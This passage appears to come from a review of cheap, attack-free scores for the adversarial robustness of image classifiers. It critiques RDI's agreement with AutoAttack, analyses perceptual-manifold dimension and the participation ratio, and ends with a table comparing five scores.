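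Talluri compared RDI with AutoAttack on ten CIFAR-10 models and reports a Kendall correlation of 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.93. This correlation is the share of model pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The exact value is unclear because elsewhere in the paper 0.82 is the result for the complete screen and 0.78 is the result for RDI alone, while the ten published pairs of scores give 0.87.

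Whichever figure is right, ten models can't show that RDI measures robustness. The five networks with 70 layers rank as the top five on both RDI and AutoAttack, so ranking by depth alone would put 25 of the 45 pairs in the right order. All ten models come from the RobustBench leaderboard and have robust accuracies between 43% and 71%, so the comparison doesn't cover ordinary networks or defences that hide their gradients. Talluri also notes that nobody has validated RDI on vision transformers, whose features may be arranged differently.

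RDI doesn't use gradients, so masking can't directly distort the calculation, but RDI isn't good at detecting masking either. In a separate test on 12 set-ups with known masking, RDI alone flagged 42%, and the complete screen flagged 92%. The screen's main signal is an average loss gradient above a fixed threshold, which Talluri set using the same 12 set-ups. A high gradient is an odd signal to choose, because many forms of masking make the gradient almost zero.

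The screening time is also uncertain, though RDI is clearly fast. Talluri reports about 12 seconds per model for RDI and 360 for AutoAttack, a 30-fold speed-up. A separate table lists 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest network, which would make RDI over 400 times faster. Either way, RDI is fast enough to use for deciding which models to attack first. Talluri's toolkit uses it this way and still runs attacks afterwards.

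### The dimension of what a network recognises

Salvatore and colleagues study all the inputs that a network confidently classifies as, for example, a cat, rather than starting from a photograph and looking for errors. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all possible inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%.

To sample this set, they start with an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. They repeat this from many starting points and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

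(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of n perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the result is 20. If one direction has ten times the variance of each of nine others, and the rest have none, the result is 3.3 because most of the variation lies in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues often contrast 3,060 with 20, but the 20 comes from a different measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. The network's value on that measure was at least 500. With CLIP, a string of random letters had a perceptual manifold of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

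They argue that such a large set must pass close to every image. Their simplified model treats the set as a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, so the total is at least (n − d)/6. On CIFAR-10, this bound is 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060.

The results for 18 CIFAR-10 networks fit this argument. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to the set grew. Most samples still looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar trend on ImageNet.

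However, part of this trend follows from the sampling method. An ordinary network needs only a small change to classify noise as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. A robust network needs a larger change, so its samples lose more of that variation. The participation ratio is therefore partly an indirect measure of the size of the change.

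The word "dimension" can also mislead. If a network is more than 90% sure of an image, it will stay that sure after a small enough change in any direction. Strictly speaking, the set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. A half-space also has full dimension, however far away its boundary is. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine the distance.

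The method takes too much computation to be a practical metric. The estimates levelled off only as the number of samples approached a million, and every sample requires its own gradient search. Even at two steps per sample, a million samples would take two million steps, more than the 1.9 million that AutoAttack's gradient attacks need for 1,000 images. The method also depends on useful gradients, and Salvatore and colleagues avoided models with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

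The dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds is more interesting as an explanation of why adversarial examples are so hard to remove. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't become robust unless this dimension falls toward that of natural images. Across their 18 networks, lower dimension was associated with greater robustness, but adversarial training could cause both. A better test would be to train networks specifically for a lower dimension and see whether they resist attacks.

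### How the scores compare

None of the five scores passes all three tests. Noise error and RDI are useful for deciding which models to examine first, but measuring adversarial robustness still requires an attack.

| Score | Ranks models as attacks do? | Withstands gradient masking? | Much cheaper than AutoAttack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in noise | No, noise training raises it without raising robust accuracy | Yes | Yes, one run per noisy image |
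| CLEVER | Unreliable, with the order reversed on three ImageNet networks | Only if the evaluator knows what to correct | No, about 27 times as many gradients for one wrong class |
| GREAT Score | Partly, 0.66 on 17 models, or 0.90 after calibration with an attack | No, larger raw scores inflate it | Yes, 800 to 2,000 times faster before calibration |
| RDI | Promising, about 0.8 (Kendall) on ten similar models | Unproven, flagged 42% of known cases | Yes, at least 30 times faster |
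| Perceptual-manifold dimension | Follows the trend over 18 networks | No, sampling needs useful gradients | No, up to a million gradient searches |
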